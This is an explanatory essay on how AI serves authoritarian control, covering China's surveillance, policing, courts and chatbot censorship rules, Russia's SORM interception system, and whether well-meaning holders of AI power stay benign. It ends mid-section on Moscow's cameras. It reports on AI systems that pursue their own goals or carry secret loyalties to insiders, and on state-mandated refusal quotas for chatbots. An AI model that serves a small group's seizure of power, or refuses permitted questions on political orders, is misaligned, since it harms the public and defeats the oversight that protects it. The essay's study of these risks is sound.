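# Authoritarian uses of advanced AI, and whether well-meaning holders of such power stay benign

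## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Some governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor their people, censor what they read and write, and find and punish dissent. This is usually called digital authoritarianism, a term that also covers the use of other digital technology to control a population. Much of the concern is about a future in which AI systems could do most of the work that police officers, censors and soldiers now do for a state.

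Governments such as China's and Russia's use AI to control their people, and more capable AI could make such rule much harder to resist. A second worry is that a company or democracy that gained the same power with good intentions might not keep those intentions.

People who fear AI in the hands of dictators often conclude that democracies must build the most capable systems first. Some people also doubt that good intentions last, and warn that whoever builds those systems first, even a democracy, may come to abuse them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds both views. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that humanity will soon receive "almost unimaginable power" and questioned whether it is mature enough to wield it (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). According to The Decoder's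 *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them resemble their autocratic adversaries. Yet he also wants them to use it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He worries that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". The Decoder adds that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking such fears to limit competition. Amodei runs one of the companies that might end up holding the power he describes, so he has both inside knowledge and an interest in the answer.

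The two views conflict most when fear of a foreign dictatorship becomes the reason for concentrating power at home. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from a careers advice organisation, illustrates this with an invented story. In 2029 an American company builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. Chinese competitors are months behind, so the US government merges all American AI development under one classified council of officials and company executives. When the president later tries to block a merger that would put 60% of the country's AI computing power under one firm, the council's own economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the president's attempt fails. The executives gain power without a coup, by coming to control the advice on which everyone else depends. The story shows how a country acting on a reasonable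 fear of authoritarian rule could lose much of its own self-government, though it is not evidence of how likely that is.

### What the terms mean

An authoritarian regime is a government that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections and that restricts the opposition, the courts and the press. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections.

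Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most of the work a state or company needs done. Current AI means today's systems, which excel at some tasks but fall short of that standard overall. The distinction matters because a government using cameras that recognise faces still needs officers to go to people's homes, but with advanced AI it might need far fewer.

Concentration of power means that a few people can impose decisions that the rest cannot resist or reverse. Wealth and influence are already very unequal, but the world is still some way from that point. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

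A benign actor is a person, company or state that intends to use power for the good of the people subject to it and accepts limits on that power. Such an actor can go wrong if it stops caring about those people. It can also go wrong while still caring about them, if it discards the limits because it now sees a court or an election as an obstacle to the good it wants to do.

Much safety research tries to make AI reliably do what its controller intends, with good reason, since a powerful system that pursues its own goals could be catastrophic. But an AI that follows instructions reliably will also do so for a controller with harmful aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, separates misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted, from misuse, in which people use AI for deliberate harm. It places concentration of power in a further category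 of systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. Amodei's essay similarly lists "misuse for seizing power" separately from "autonomy risks", Gizmodo reports.

Making AI obedient may even remove a deterrent to seizing power, since 80,000 Hours observes that someone tempted to do so with AI might hold back if the AI could turn on them. The two problems do share some remedies. Audits that look for hidden goals in an AI system can expose both a system that has drifted from its makers' aims and one that an insider has secretly made loyal to himself. But these audits help only if someone outside the controlling group has the right to carry them out.

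### Three tasks and two dangers

Any state that rules by repression must know what people do, shape what they think, and force them to comply. Secret police files, state newspapers and prisons served these purposes long before computers existed.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) names surveillance, predictive policing and control of information as the main areas in which AI supports authoritarian practices. Surveillance lets a state learn what people do, and control of information lets it shape what they think. Predictive policing uses data to flag people or places as likely sources of crime or unrest before anything has happened, which helps the state decide whom to question or detain. The paper stresses that AI did not originate any of these practices. AI can, however, extend their reach, cut their cost and make it harder to establish who is responsible for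 a decision.

A ruler who does all this well still faces two threats, around which the political scientist Milan Svolik built a general theory of dictatorship in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Svolik calls the threat from the masses the problem of authoritarian control, and the threat from the elites with whom a dictator governs the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. The two are connected because a ruler who cannot hold down a population alone must rely on generals, party officials and police chiefs, and people with enough power to protect him also have enough power to remove him.

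Magaloni's *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that a dictator can't secure his allies' loyalty just by offering them a share of power, because they have reason to doubt the offer if nothing stops him from going back on it later. Allies who expect abuse do better by plotting than by investing in the regime, so the dictator is in permanent danger from them and from outside rivals. Ruling parties and elections, even unfair ones, can help because they make the promise to share power more believable.

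The same difficulty applies to a benign actor. If a company or government pledges to use overwhelming power well, other people may have no way to enforce that pledge. Whether they should believe it depends partly on the character of those who make it, and partly on whether anyone could still hold them to it once they had that power.

### Acton's letter

The best-known statement about power and character comes from a quarrel over how to write history. Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote a critical review of Mandell Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton himself edited. First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts that Creighton printed the review but complained in private about the charge that he had whitewashed the popes. Acton replied on 5 April 1887, in a letter that survives in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887).

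Creighton had wanted historians to judge people in authority with some indulgence. Acton refused to presume in favour of popes and kings. He replied that any presumption should be against the holders of power, and should grow as their power grew. Almost immediately afterwards he wrote the famous sentence "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People who quote it usually leave out his next claim, that "great men are almost always bad men", even when they have only influence and no formal authority.

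Those two sentences describe different things. If holding office makes people worse, a decent person who takes it is at risk. If great men are mostly bad before they hold any authority, the problem is a selection effect, meaning that the powerful behave badly because of who seeks and wins power. Acton believed both and did not try to separate them. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a well-meaning AI company, because choosing leaders carefully would help against selection but do little against corruption.

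Acton argued from a list of cases. He blamed the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries for building a system of religious persecution, with its own tribunal and laws. He repeated reports that Elizabeth I had asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III had ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. He included both Protestants and Catholics to show that his complaint was against men in authority in general. But he chose only powerful people and compared them with nobody else, so he could not show that power caused the crimes. He offered the maxim as a rule for historians, whose judgment has to be strict enough to make up for the law when it cannot reach a ruler.

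Part of the correspondence bears directly on benign actors. In a set of maxims for historians that he attached, Acton held that killing for religious motives is morally worse than killing for private or political ones, because such crimes come from *pars melior nostri*, the better part of us. He feared people whose commitment to a good cause had led them to believe that the end justifies the means. He told Creighton that "there is no worse heresy" than the belief that "the office sanctifies the holder of it".

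### From lasting dictatorship to AI

The economist Bryan Caplan added technology to Acton's warning more than a century later, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection on threats to humanity as a whole. The volume treated totalitarianism and artificial intelligence as separate risks.

Totalitarian regimes are a narrower class than authoritarian ones. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, Caplan (2008) describes them as governments that try to remake human behaviour, and borrows the historian Richard Pipes's list of their features: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay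 in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. If he is right, a ruler whose power was secure could still have reasons to use terror.

In extracts from a draft published on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by chance. Hitler's Reich fell to foreign armies in under thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao, so in both cases the system softened under a new leader. Caplan concluded that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on how it handles succession, and that rival free countries make succession hard to manage. A state that shuts its future leaders off from the outside world falls behind its rivals, but one that lets them see how others live risks their losing faith in the system.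 He therefore feared any technology that helps with succession, and any political movement towards a single world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind. The historical evidence on succession is thin, because it comes only from the Soviet Union and China.

In an extract published by Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls 5% much too high, but for a stricter outcome, a regime that lasts forever. Caplan also argued that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could become the excuse for world government. This is an early form of the concern about benign actors, that people who set out to save humanity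 could build the institutions that make tyranny possible.

80,000 Hours quotes a research agenda by the AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe that lists "robust totalitarianism" among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. Dafoe's examples of enabling technology include lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere, and he expected them to shift power from the public to leaders in democracies as well. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote of an "enforced dystopia" that AI could help to stabilise through automated monitoring of streets and online life. Ord was less certain that technology would favour rulers, noting that encrypted messages and the internet also help rebels and that the forces might stay in balance.

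In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a general survey of AI dangers, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write that AI could let an ever smaller group watch and control a population without enlisting millions of citizens as functionaries. Like Caplan, they note that a dictator's death has often given reformers an opening, whereas an AI system that keeps a regime running does not die. They also agree with him that such rule could begin with good intentions. A government alarmed by AI-assisted terrorism might adopt intense surveillance and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority, and this "overcorrection" could become permanent rule. They still accept that some restriction is necessary, but they would prefer that the most dangerous systems, if they exist at all, be controlled by a democratically accountable body with strong checks and balances.

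80,000 Hours' 2025 briefing on power concentration argues, under the heading "Power corrupts", that even well-meaning rulers would have no incentive to serve most people once their position was secure, and would face no consequences for changing course when other people's interests became inconvenient. Unlike Acton's argument, this one doesn't require the rulers' character to change, only that nobody is left who can hold them to account. The briefing also allows that power may stay widely spread, because AI may turn out less capable than feared or because voters, courts and the press may successfully defend their position.

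### Differences between states, and between kinds of evidence

Neither side of the usual contrast is uniform. Svolik distinguishes dictatorships in which one man rules for decades from those with regular, institutionalised changes of leader, and in 2012 he gave China as an example of the second type. Six years later, China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms, which makes the example dated and shows that a regime can move from the second type towards the first. Russia and China also differ in wealth, technical capacity and how their rulers control elites.

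Democracies vary as well, and some use tools that resemble those of their adversaries. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a Chinese policing platform called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and Russia's Sfera system. They found weak oversight, gaps in regulation and the reuse of administrative data for policing in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ markedly between types of government. Six cases, chosen partly because enough English-language documentation existed, cannot establish how common such features are. Similar software also does not make Britain an authoritarian regime, because British voters can remove the government that sends out the vans.

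Official statements, procurement notices, technical audits and investigative reporting document how states use current AI, with gaps where programmes are secret. Nobody has yet observed a state that runs on advanced AI, so claims about how such a state would behave, or how long it would last, are forecasts based on older dictatorships and on reasoning about incentives. These forecasts warrant less confidence than the evidence on current uses.

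## How does China use AI to watch, police and censor its people?

The Chinese Communist Party has kept detailed records on its citizens since it took power in 1949. Work units reported on their staff, household registration (the *hukou*) tied people to one place, and the state kept secret political files on people throughout their lives. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* explains that these tools became much less effective after 1979, when people began to move for work and find jobs outside the state. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security started the Golden Shield Project to connect police databases across the country. In 2003 the ministry began to adopt "intelligence-led policing", a model that British police had developed in the 1990s. AI later took over particular tasks within this existing system.

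### From the camera to the front door

AI does little in the first stage of surveillance, which is collecting information. *The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, reports that China publishes no full count of its cameras, but outside estimates generally run to hundreds of millions. Phones reveal their owners' locations. Real-name rules tie phone numbers and many services to a national identity card, and in some places even buying petrol leaves a record under the buyer's name. People also gather a great deal of information by hand. Cities divide neighbourhoods into small units called grids, a system first tried in Beijing in 2004, and grid workers report on each grid's residents.

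AI greatly helps Chinese police identify people on camera. Facial recognition became reliable enough for wide use in the 2010s, and software can now match a face in street footage to an identity photograph without an officer looking at either. Police combine this with phone tracking and databases of fingerprints or DNA. In 2022 they used such tools to trace even masked protesters to their homes.

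Merging the records is harder, because cameras, police files and city services often belong to different offices with different software. Shanghai's Pudong district built a "City Brain" for this purpose in 2018. It tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and foreign media reported in 2021 that it drew on at least 290,000 cameras. Townships and villages run smaller platforms beneath it. In 2023 the town of Zhangjiang ordered one from the technology company Baidu to spot illegally parked cars and street vendors and to raise an alarm when crowds gathered. Ryan and colleagues point out that the same equipment therefore serves both rubbish collection and the control of protest.

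The merged data can then produce a flag, an alert that a person or event needs attention. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025 Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to help process its data, and many police bureaus announced similar steps that year. Such announcements deserve some caution because officials want to look modern and vendors want to sell their products. Ryan and colleagues accept that some of the capabilities they describe may be propaganda or marketing.

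People mostly handle what happens next. An officer might visit someone, question them, issue a warning, stop them from travelling or arrest them. Software can impose some restrictions by itself. During the pandemic, for example, health codes on people's phones turned red and shut them out of trains and buildings.

### Social credit

China has no national score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour, though many foreign accounts describe one. The central government published a plan for a "social credit system" in 2014, and the name covers several separate schemes, many of which deal with companies rather than individuals.

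The most forceful part of China's social credit system is a court blacklist of people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on the list are barred from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Some cities have also run their own points schemes. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident with 1,000 points and added or deducted points for conduct such as volunteering or traffic offences. Sesame Credit, which many outsiders mistook for a government score, is a commercial product from the company behind the payment app Alipay.

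These schemes can still do harm. For example, a critic who has lost a libel case can be blacklisted and may struggle to get off the list. But the schemes depend mainly on ordinary administrative records and involve little AI. By contrast, a police platform in Xinjiang did sort a whole population by suspicion.

### How the Xinjiang platform worked

Xinjiang, in China's north-west, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities carried out mass detentions there. They held up to a million people in "political education" camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to gather data on everyone in the region and to send officers the names of people to investigate.

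Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The researchers reconstructed many of the forms and instructions that officers saw, but without a password they could not look inside the central system. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention and 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which let users get around censorship.

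Most of the triggers were everyday acts. Officers received alerts about people who:

- used an unusual amount of electricity
- drove a car, carried an identity card or used a phone registered to someone else
- had a phone that dropped off the network
- left their registered area, or stayed abroad "too long"
- were related to someone who had taken out a new phone number.

When the system raised an alert about a resident's electricity use, an officer saw the dates and meter readings, questioned the resident, and picked a reason from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farm work, tools with no reasonable household use, and "no explanation". The officer also had to decide whether the police should investigate further. Filling stations made drivers swipe their identity cards, and the system compared the person buying petrol with the car's registered owner to catch people driving someone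 else's car.

Human Rights Watch found that many of the platform's alerts followed simple conditional rules ("if a, then b"), and concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than officials claimed. The group could not establish how much the central system used more advanced analysis. The platform also required a lot of labour. Since 2014 Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, and the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. One official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

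Police used checkpoints to act on the alerts and restrict people's movement. Some checkpoints had machines that secretly read identifying numbers from the phones of people passing through. When the system matched a person, it could send officers an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest. A week after his release from detention, a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm as he entered a shopping centre. Police told him to stay away from public places. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer said that was better than the alternative.

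In the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), the party body running the crackdown reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officers sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention, together 67% of those flagged. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not detain 5,508 for the time being. The bulletin is one of the "China Cables", classified papers that ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published in 2019 and that linguists and other experts verified.

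The bulletin also lists the problems officers found when checking the names. Some people had moved away, some phones were not registered under a real name, and some identity papers belonged to dead people. The committee called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officers to track them down, rather than doubting the list, so an error in the data could make someone look more dangerous. People with several tags were also to be treated more harshly. Ryan and colleagues add that early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question.

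The bulletin does not show how many of the 24,412 people had planned or committed violence. It covers one week in one part of Xinjiang at the height of the campaign, and the app dates from the same year, so neither shows how the platform works in 2026. Together, they do show that a state needs little AI for mass detention if it has enough officers and no courts to stop it.

### The camera upgrade of 2026

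Outside Xinjiang, police have had fewer officers per resident, and their cameras mainly helped them find people they already wanted. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times investigation of May 2026, based on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people in the industry. Much of the network dated from the mid-2010s. It ran on worn-out hardware and sent its footage to central data centres. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told the newspaper that the old system was reactive and poor at predicting the intentions of people not on a watch list.

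Hikvision and Huawei now sell cameras with computer vision and language models built in. The cameras can raise an alert about erratic driving, a forming crowd, a trespasser or someone who seems about to jump from a bridge. Hikvision's newest products also let an officer search for clips by typing a description, such as "a woman wearing a red hat". The earlier system needed a picture to match. Police often start with only a witness's description, and searching the footage by hand could take days.

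The push followed a 2024 directive from Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, after a series of violent attacks on the public. Experts linked the attacks to a mental health crisis that lockdowns and a weak economy had made worse. The attackers often had no record that would have put them on a watch list.

Planned spending on overhauling China's camera network is small so far. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc đại tu một trong những mạng lưới camera giám sát*, a Vietnamese summary of the same investigation, reports that budgets in 12 recent tenders ranged from under 1 million to 10 million yuan per district or county. Analysts put the cost of the original build-out at about 300 billion yuan. China has roughly 2,800 counties and districts, so even if each spent 10 million yuan, the total would be about 28 billion, less than a tenth of the original cost. Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede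 înainte să te miști* reports that Yaodu in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) in one tender for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour. Hikvision does not bid for such contracts itself, but its distributors do.

Some agencies save more money by keeping their old cameras and replacing only the servers with computers that can run AI on site. A state that already owns the cameras can therefore gain new abilities at modest cost. Early installations are concentrated in dense city areas and around military and government buildings, but a dozen tenders are too few to tell how far the upgrade has spread.

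The tenders also don't show how well the software predicts anything. Finding a red hat has a clear right answer, but judging from a person's movements whether he intends to attack someone is much harder. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, companies displayed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation", according to Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*. Even if such claims are wrong, a false reading could do harm if an officer believed it.

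### Courts and prisons

An arrested person may encounter AI again in court. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025, while insisting that AI would only assist and never decide a case. Its practical reasons were large backlogs, too few well-trained lawyers, and sentences that varied widely for similar crimes.

In 2019 Shanghai launched the "206 System", which the voice-recognition company iFlyTek developed. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, checks whether the evidence is complete, and assesses whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how great a "social danger" he poses. Two academics with inside access, using data from 2018 to 2021, found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final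 recommendation but did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the defence could not challenge the recommendation.

Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, and added DeepSeek in March 2025. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison, or wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, has to explain why and obtain approval. In both examples leniency takes extra work, so a prosecutor in a hurry has a reason to follow the harsher recommendation.

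Other parts of China have followed. Anhui province reports that its system cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50% to 70%. In 2024, Shenzhen introduced a system that drafts judgments for a judge to confirm, so far only in civil and commercial cases. Courts in other countries also use AI. Brazilian courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs, and parts of Malaysia use AI to recommend sentences. China differs mainly in its courts, which acquitted only 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7%. The party supervises judges, prosecutors and police.

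State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in August 2023. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a roll-call camera flagged inmates who seemed angry so that a psychologist could step in. Yancheng Prison, which holds high-profile inmates, was installing a network that would track each of them around the clock and produce a daily report. Fujian's prison authority said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments. A prisoner has nobody independent to appeal to if a camera misreads his face, and he may learn to hide what he feels.

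### Censorship of language models, and by them

Chatbots created a new problem for censorship because they write answers that no censor has seen. The government responded by making companies responsible for what their models produce.

Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and interim measures on generative AI followed in 2023. Providers must keep content in line with "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion or harms the national image. They must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Ryan and colleagues describe this registry as a pre-approval system that stops politically unacceptable models from reaching the public.

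A national standard issued in 2025 turns these duties into numbers:

- A provider must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable".
- It must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass.
- It must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk. In a random test of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
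- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

The last rule shows that the authorities do not want models that avoid every difficult subject, because businesses would have little use for them. Some categories cover dangers that any country would recognise, such as terrorism, but the largest group concerns violations of socialist values. A companion set of test questions, created partly by a Fudan University laboratory, includes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as an example of a violation.

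Earlier research had tested Chinese models on text, so ASPI's team tested them on 200 images. Most were on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Hong Kong protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and the rest were controls. The team asked each model, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to describe each image and explain its likely meaning, and ran every test three times. They then counted refusals and searched the answers for key terms. To compare meaning, they converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured the cosine distance between answers, where 0 means nearly identical and 1 means no overlap. They subtracted the distance found for the control images so that ordinary variation would not look like censorship.

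| Model and where it ran | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Left out key terms | Used cautious framing | Changed with the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | no | no | no | no | no |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | no | no | no | yes | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | yes | not tested | no |
| Ernie (Baidu) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| GLM (Zhipu), US host | no | no | yes | no | yes |
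| GLM, Singapore host | yes | yes | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen (Alibaba), US host | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen, Singapore host | yes | yes | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images through Alibaba's own service in Singapore. Through an American host, it answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and 65% in Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong). The Alibaba service's filter must account for much of the gap. But Qwen still refused some prompts through the American host, which suggests that training had built those refusals into the model itself. Alibaba's service also refused some pictures of protests that had nothing to do with China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

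Slanted answers are harder for users to notice than refusals. When asked in English about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, but in Simplified Chinese it told the user to resist the "infiltration of cults". The distance measure can miss small but important shifts. Qwen's English and Chinese answers about infant deaths in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, scored only 0.08 apart, yet the English answer blamed government policy while the Chinese one stressed famine and medical shortages.

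These results have limits. DeepSeek's model was small and may have left things out because it failed to recognise them. ChatGPT declined to name Hu Jintao, a former president of China, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules. The researchers could not use services based in China, which require a Chinese phone number or a business account, so people inside the country may face stricter filters than the test found. Companies have since released newer models.

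Chinese platforms also use AI to censor their users. The law makes every platform police what its users post, which has created a market for tools that do it cheaply. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, sells smaller companies a system that checks text, images, sound and video, and another of its tools can monitor group chats at work. Baidu's product sorts posts by risk, blocks clear violations and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers, whose decisions help train the model. ByteDance, which runs the short-video app Douyin, filters videos before its software recommends them widely. A platform can also leave a post online but rank it so low that few people see it.

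The companies still need human censors, because satire and coded language are hard for software to detect and the party keeps changing what it allows. ASPI researchers read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that employers wanted "political acumen" and a feel for the news. More than 3,000 recruitment firms were supplying censorship staff in 2025, according to Open Technology Fund research that Ryan and colleagues cite. Engineers described the work on chatbots as a game of Whac-a-Mole. In one case, Baidu's Ernie Bot ended a conversation as soon as a user asked for a yellow bear in a red shirt, a veiled reference to Xi Jinping.

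### Minority languages and people abroad

Automated censorship has also worked poorly in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Commercial models handle these languages badly because few customers would pay for anything better, so platforms have relied on human reviewers who can read them. The government is now paying for better models. ASPI found that it is developing, and in some cases already testing, systems to analyse public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, sound and video. Their stated purpose is to monitor and control communication in those languages. If the models work well, the state will no longer be limited by how many loyal Uyghur or Tibetan speakers it can hire.

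Ryan and colleagues add that China wants to use this technology on speakers of these languages in countries along the Belt and Road, its network of overseas infrastructure projects. Xinjiang officials have already pressed Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims abroad for their addresses, phone numbers and places of work or study, and they have strong leverage over those whose relatives are still at home. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin was living abroad when an official phoned her mother in Xinjiang and accused the mother of lying about how long she had had her phone number. Frightened, the mother got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for using it to call Aylin.

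American AI companies have seen other parts of this work because some of the people doing it used their products. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool meant to monitor social media for anti-Chinese protests in Western countries. The users claimed to be sending their findings to Chinese authorities. That October, OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and others with police records.

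OpenAI's February 2026 report described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the same person used it to edit progress reports on a large operation against critics abroad, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In one case, operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. This information comes only from OpenAI, and the tools described in a proposal may never have been built. OpenAI also sees only its own users, and Chinese agencies have capable models of their own, so its reports probably miss most of this activity.

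### The government's case, and what the public thinks

The Chinese government says that surveillance keeps people safe. There had been violence in Xinjiang, including the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014, and a 2019 government white paper claimed that the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. In its reply to the China Cables, which ICIJ published, the government denied that any orders for detention camps existed and described the camps as vocational training centres. It also said that Xinjiang was "much safer", citing a 40% rise in tourism.

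Such figures cannot show what the surveillance achieved. Tourism can grow in a region where residents live in fear, and outsiders cannot check the count of terrorists because Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly. Human Rights Watch also found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the Xinjiang platform monitored had no clear connection with terrorism, which casts further doubt on the official account.

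The argument is stronger for ordinary crime and emergencies. Cameras do help police find fugitives, and an alert about a person on a bridge could save a life. Hong Kong's police made this case in November 2026, when they switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network. According to *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the police said that the technology could find children lost in crowds, that officers would review every match and that they would keep personal data for no more than six months. The police also listed national security among its purposes. Hong Kong's courts have jailed opposition politicians and activists for national security offences, so the police could also use the network to find government critics.

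Many Chinese people say they approve. When the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 internet users in 2018, 80% supported social credit systems. In a later survey by Kostka and colleagues, Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition more readily than Germans, Britons or Americans did. Some of this support probably reflects experience of fraud and street crime, but some depends on what people have been allowed to know. When Xu, Kostka and Cao told a group of Chinese students in an experiment that the state could use social credit for repression, support fell.

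Fear may also shape the answers. In a 2024 study in *The China Quarterly*, Carter, Carter and Schick tested for preference falsification, which means professing support that one does not feel. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents backed the Communist Party. When people reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones, support was between 50% and 70%. Polls that ask people directly about surveillance may overstate approval in the same way.

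## How does Russia use AI for control, and where does it fall short?

Russia's security services can demand almost any record of who called, wrote to or paid whom, but they have much less AI than China's police to analyze those records. They have added machine learning piece by piece to a wiretapping system from the 1990s, Moscow's cameras, and the equipment that blocks websites.

### SORM

Telecom operators in Russia must connect their networks to the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main domestic security agency, through SORM ("System for Operative Investigative Activities"). Meduza's *Russia's surveillance expansion isn't really about telecoms anymore* describes SORM as a server with a dedicated line to the FSB's own equipment. The FSB receives calls, text messages and internet traffic, along with subscribers' addresses, bank details and locations.

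The system grew in stages. According to Privacy International's *Lawful interception*, the communications ministry approved the first SORM document in 1992. SORM-1 intercepts telephone calls, SORM-2 intercepts internet traffic, and SORM-3 gathers data from all media and stores it for three years. A 2016 package of laws, named after the politician Irina Yarovaya, requires companies themselves to keep the content of every message and call for six months. Telecom operators must also keep metadata, such as the time and place of a call, for at least three years. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the package also gives the security services remote access and obliges internet providers to help the FSB decode encrypted messages.

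According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Big Brother SORM mass surveillance system*, officers technically need a court's approval to intercept anything, but in practice this has become a formality. Contractors linked to the FSB install the equipment, and the data go straight to FSB terminals, so operators cannot see whose calls the officers are listening to and have no chance to object.

SORM now reaches well beyond telecoms. In 2026 the Digital Development Ministry issued technical rules for connecting to it any organisation that runs its own block of internet addresses, which can include banks, universities and companies such as Gazprom. Earlier laws obliged these organisations to keep three years of records on what their users do, pay for and look up. Meduza also reports that since April 2026 the FSB has had the right to take copies, free of charge, of any organisation's databases that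 it needs for its work.

The Insider, an independent Russian investigative outlet, reports in *AI in an iron grip* that software now transcribes phone conversations in real time, which lets officers search calls they wouldn't have time to listen to. Officers can also compare a phone's location with footage from facial recognition cameras. The Insider doesn't say how many calls the software handles, and the software may be used mainly to follow people the FSB already suspects.

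### Moscow's cameras and the Glukhin case

Moscow police add photographs of people they are looking for to a watch list, and facial recognition software compares them with the faces that pass a camera. If the software finds a match, it alerts officers, who can stop the person at a station or on a train.

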